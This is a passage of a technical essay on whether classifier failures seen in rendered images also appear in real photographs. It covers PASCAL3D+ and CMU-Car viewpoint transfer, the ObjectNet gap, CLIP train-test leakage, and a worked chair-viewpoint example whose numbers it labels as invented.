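| Trained on | PASCAL3D+ | CMU-Car | Renders of a new car | Fully rendered scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
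| PASCAL3D+ | 16° | 6° | 18° | 14° |
| CMU-Car | 29.5° | 2° | 27° | 13° |
| Renders | 18° | 6° | 2° | 8° |

The network trained on renders did much better on PASCAL3D+ than the one trained on CMU-Car photographs, and it did as well on CMU-Car as the one trained on PASCAL3D+. The researchers concluded that adapting from renders to photographs seems no harder than adapting from one set of photographs to another.

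The comparison favours the renders somewhat. Training used 819,000 renders, but only about 5,000 PASCAL3D+ photographs and at most 3,240 from CMU-Car. The renders also had patches of PASCAL photographs as backgrounds. Training on only 5,000 renders raised the error on PASCAL3D+ from 18 to 22 degrees, still below the 29.5 degrees for CMU-Car. The CMU-Car photographs also cover an unusually narrow range, since they were all taken in streets from standing height.

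The top row is more relevant to rendered sweeps because its network was trained on photographs and tested on renders. The network's error was 16 degrees on photographs from the collection it was trained on, 18 on one set of renders and 14 on the other. These similar errors are encouraging, although each rendered test used only one car. The network's task was also to report the angle, so the result may not apply to naming objects seen from different angles.

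The study also shows how photographs can make renders look worse than they are. PASCAL3D+ has many cars seen from the front and back, and a network trained on it does best at those common angles. On a sample with equal numbers of every angle, the two-degree advantage of training on photographs disappeared: the network trained on photographs had an error of 26.5 degrees and the one trained on renders 26.0. The advantage may therefore have come from the mix of angles rather than the graphics.

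A sensible precaution is to use two collections of photographs with different faults. If the drop is 30 points on renders, 28 in one collection and 10 in the other, the renders roughly match the first collection, and the tester should look for the problem in the second. If it is 30 on renders and about 10 in both collections, the graphics are the more likely cause. All three sets of images must pose a similar task. The iLab toys and the rendered CarsCG cars, for example, differ in too many ways for this comparison.

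### How much of the ObjectNet gap is style

Barbu and colleagues attribute the loss of 40 to 45 points on ObjectNet to their controls, which randomized rotation, room and viewpoint. The pictures might also be hard for a more ordinary reason, such as the look of phone photographs taken indoors. To test this, they made a one-time exception to their ban on training and retrained the last layer of a ResNet-152 on some of the ObjectNet images. The third column compares the gain from retraining with that loss.

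| ObjectNet images per class | Accuracy, classes shared with ImageNet | Share of the gap recovered | Accuracy, all 313 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29% | – | – |
| 8 | 39% | 22–25% | 23% |
| 16 | 45% | 36–40% | 28% |
| 64 | 50% | 47–53% | 31% |

Barbu and colleagues consider these gains small. They cite a survey by Kornblith, Shlens and Le in which training on eight images per class raised accuracy by about 37 points on average across 11 other datasets. They argue that if a few examples teach a network what a dataset looks like, the remaining difficulty must come from the controls.

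The comparison with the survey is weak. The survey's gains appear to start from networks trained on one image per class of the new dataset, so those networks were mostly learning what the classes were. The ResNet-152 had less left to learn, because it had already learned the shared ObjectNet classes from roughly a thousand ImageNet photographs each. The ResNet-152's gains are also not that small, since 64 images per class recovered about half of the gap.

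We can't simply attribute the recovered half to style, though. The ObjectNet images used for training also showed objects in random rotations and rooms, so the network may have learned to handle some of that variation. Its accuracy may also have risen because it had fewer labels to choose from, if the new last layer covered only the shared classes instead of ImageNet's 1,000. Either effect would make style look more important than it is.

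The half that remained isn't necessarily due to the controls either, because retraining the last layer is a poor way to fix a difference in style. In *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts*, Lee, Chen and colleagues (2022) retrained different parts of a network while freezing the rest. For changes to the image itself, such as blur or noise, retraining the earliest layers worked best. In one test, on medical images from hospitals with different lighting, a CLIP model scored 86.2% without retraining, 90.1% after retraining the last layer and 95.6% after retraining the first. Retraining the last layer therefore produced less than half the gain of retraining the first. If ObjectNet's phone photographs differ from ImageNet in a similar way, much of the remaining gap could still be due to style.

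Neither explanation probably accounts for some of the gap, since cropping to the labelled object recovers part of it. The low scores on all 313 classes don't show which explanation is right, because the list contains categories that are hard to tell apart in any photograph, such as "drinking cup", "plastic cup" and "mug". Bad pictures are not the main problem, since seven people in a preliminary test by Barbu and colleagues were right about 95% of the time when asked which objects were present.

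The evidence therefore doesn't establish that the controls explain the rest. To check this without breaking the licence, a tester could take new phone photographs of upright household objects in their usual rooms and retrain a classifier on them, including its early layers. This would teach the classifier what phone pictures look like but nothing about overturned chairs, so any improvement on ObjectNet would be due mostly to style.

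### Test photographs in the training data

A model trained on the test photographs may recognize them at every angle because it has seen them before. This leakage makes the drop measured on photographs too small, so a real failure can look like an artifact of synthesis. Leaked renders would instead make the drop measured on renders too small.

The available evidence is reassuring for CLIP and ObjectNet. In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) searched LAION-400M, a public collection of about 400 million captioned web images, for near-duplicates of test images. They found near-duplicates for 1,553 of the 50,889 drawings in ImageNet-Sketch, but none for the 18,574 ObjectNet images in the shared classes.

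A training image can also raise a model's test score without being a duplicate of a test image. Mayilvahanan and colleagues therefore removed every LAION image that resembled an ObjectNet image more closely than any ImageNet training image did, about 266,000 of 201 million, and trained CLIP again from scratch. Accuracy on ObjectNet fell from 43.99% to 43.73%. Removing images similar to other test sets gave ObjectNet scores between 44.12% and 45.33%, so the drop is too small to mean much. When they removed images similar to ImageNet-Sketch in the same way, accuracy on the sketches fell from 50.21% to 44.78%.

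These results apply to one model design and one training collection from 2021. Mayilvahanan and colleagues measured similarity with a CLIP model and may have missed some similar images. Developers have since had years to collect ObjectNet pictures from the web, and outsiders can't search a company's private training set.

ObjectNet's red border is meant to warn developers not to train on its images and to let outsiders check a public training set for them. Barbu and colleagues introduced the border because training and test images had already overlapped by accident, for example between ImageNet and a well-known dataset of bird photographs.

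The border only partly guards against leakage, because cropping removes it, shrinking a large photograph can blur it away, and developers have to look for it. Walk-around videos are a bigger worry, because researchers openly train on CO3D and MVImgNet, and a newer model's training data may include them too. The safest check is to photograph a few dozen new objects after the model's training ends. If the drop on these is much larger than on the public photographs, leakage is a likely explanation.

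### A worked case: the chair from below

Suppose a tester wants to check the claim that a pretrained classifier loses at least 20 points on chairs when the camera moves from 10 degrees above to 60 degrees below, at the same azimuth. The numbers here are invented.

On renders of 60 chairs, accuracy falls from 88% to 46%, a drop of 42 points with a standard error of 5. The 95% range for the drop is 32 to 52 points, all of it above 20, so the renders show the effect.

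The tester first tries existing photographs. In walk-around videos of 200 chairs, accuracy is 3 points lower at the lowest camera positions than at the usual height, with a range of 0 to 6. This does not establish a case of "only the renders", because even the lowest cameras were slightly above the seat. When the tester recomputes the rendered drop for those heights, it is 4 points, so the renders and the videos agree where they overlap. Neither result covers views from 60 degrees below.

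ObjectNet has some photographs of overturned chairs, which show a similar side of the chair to the rendering. Suppose 12 of these photographs are suitable and the classifier gets half of them right. The standard error for these photographs alone is about 14 points, so the true accuracy could be from about 22% to 78%. The photographs also differ from the rendering in the floor and the hands holding the chairs.

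At this stage, the tester should report the verdict as "cannot be decided with these photographs" and explain that the videos don't reach the angle and ObjectNet has too few suitable chairs. Writing "not confirmed on real photographs" would suggest that someone had run an adequate test.

The tester then plans new photographs. From the renders, the drop seems to vary between chairs with a standard deviation of about 32 points. The test needs about 36 chairs to show that the drop in photographs is below 20 points if the true drop is 5, and 17 chairs to show that it is above 20 if the true drop is 42. The tester decides to photograph 40 chairs and doesn't look at the scores until all the photographs are finished, because adding chairs until the result looks clear would be another way of selecting a favourable score.

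Each chair stands on a sheet of thick glass with the same plain cloth behind it in both views. The lamps and the camera distance stay fixed relative to the chair. The view from below has glass in front of the camera, so the tester holds a similar sheet in front of the camera for the view from above. Otherwise, reflections would change along with the viewpoint. The tester chooses chairs that the classifier recognizes in a separate set of upright photographs taken earlier.

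Accuracy on the photographs is 86% from above and 52% from below, a drop of 34 points (standard error 5.1, range 24 to 44). The renderings and the photographs now both show the effect, and the claim holds for this classifier. The drop in the photographs is about 81% of the rendered drop, but that share could be anywhere from roughly half to all of it, so the graphics may still have added to the rendered drop.

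If the drop had been 4 points with the same standard error, the range would have run from 6 points better to 14 points worse, and the claim would have failed because 14 is below 20. The tester could have said that most of the rendered drop was an artifact, but not that all of it was, since up to a third might have remained.

To interpret the 34 points, the tester shows the photographs taken from below to people who haven't seen the chairs before, and they identify 97% correctly. The view therefore contains enough information, and the failure can fairly be blamed on the classifier. The result is consistent with the classifier relying on familiar views, but showing that it uses a shortcut would take one more experiment. For example, if the classifier looks for the top of the seat, it should also tend to label small square tables photographed from above as "chair".
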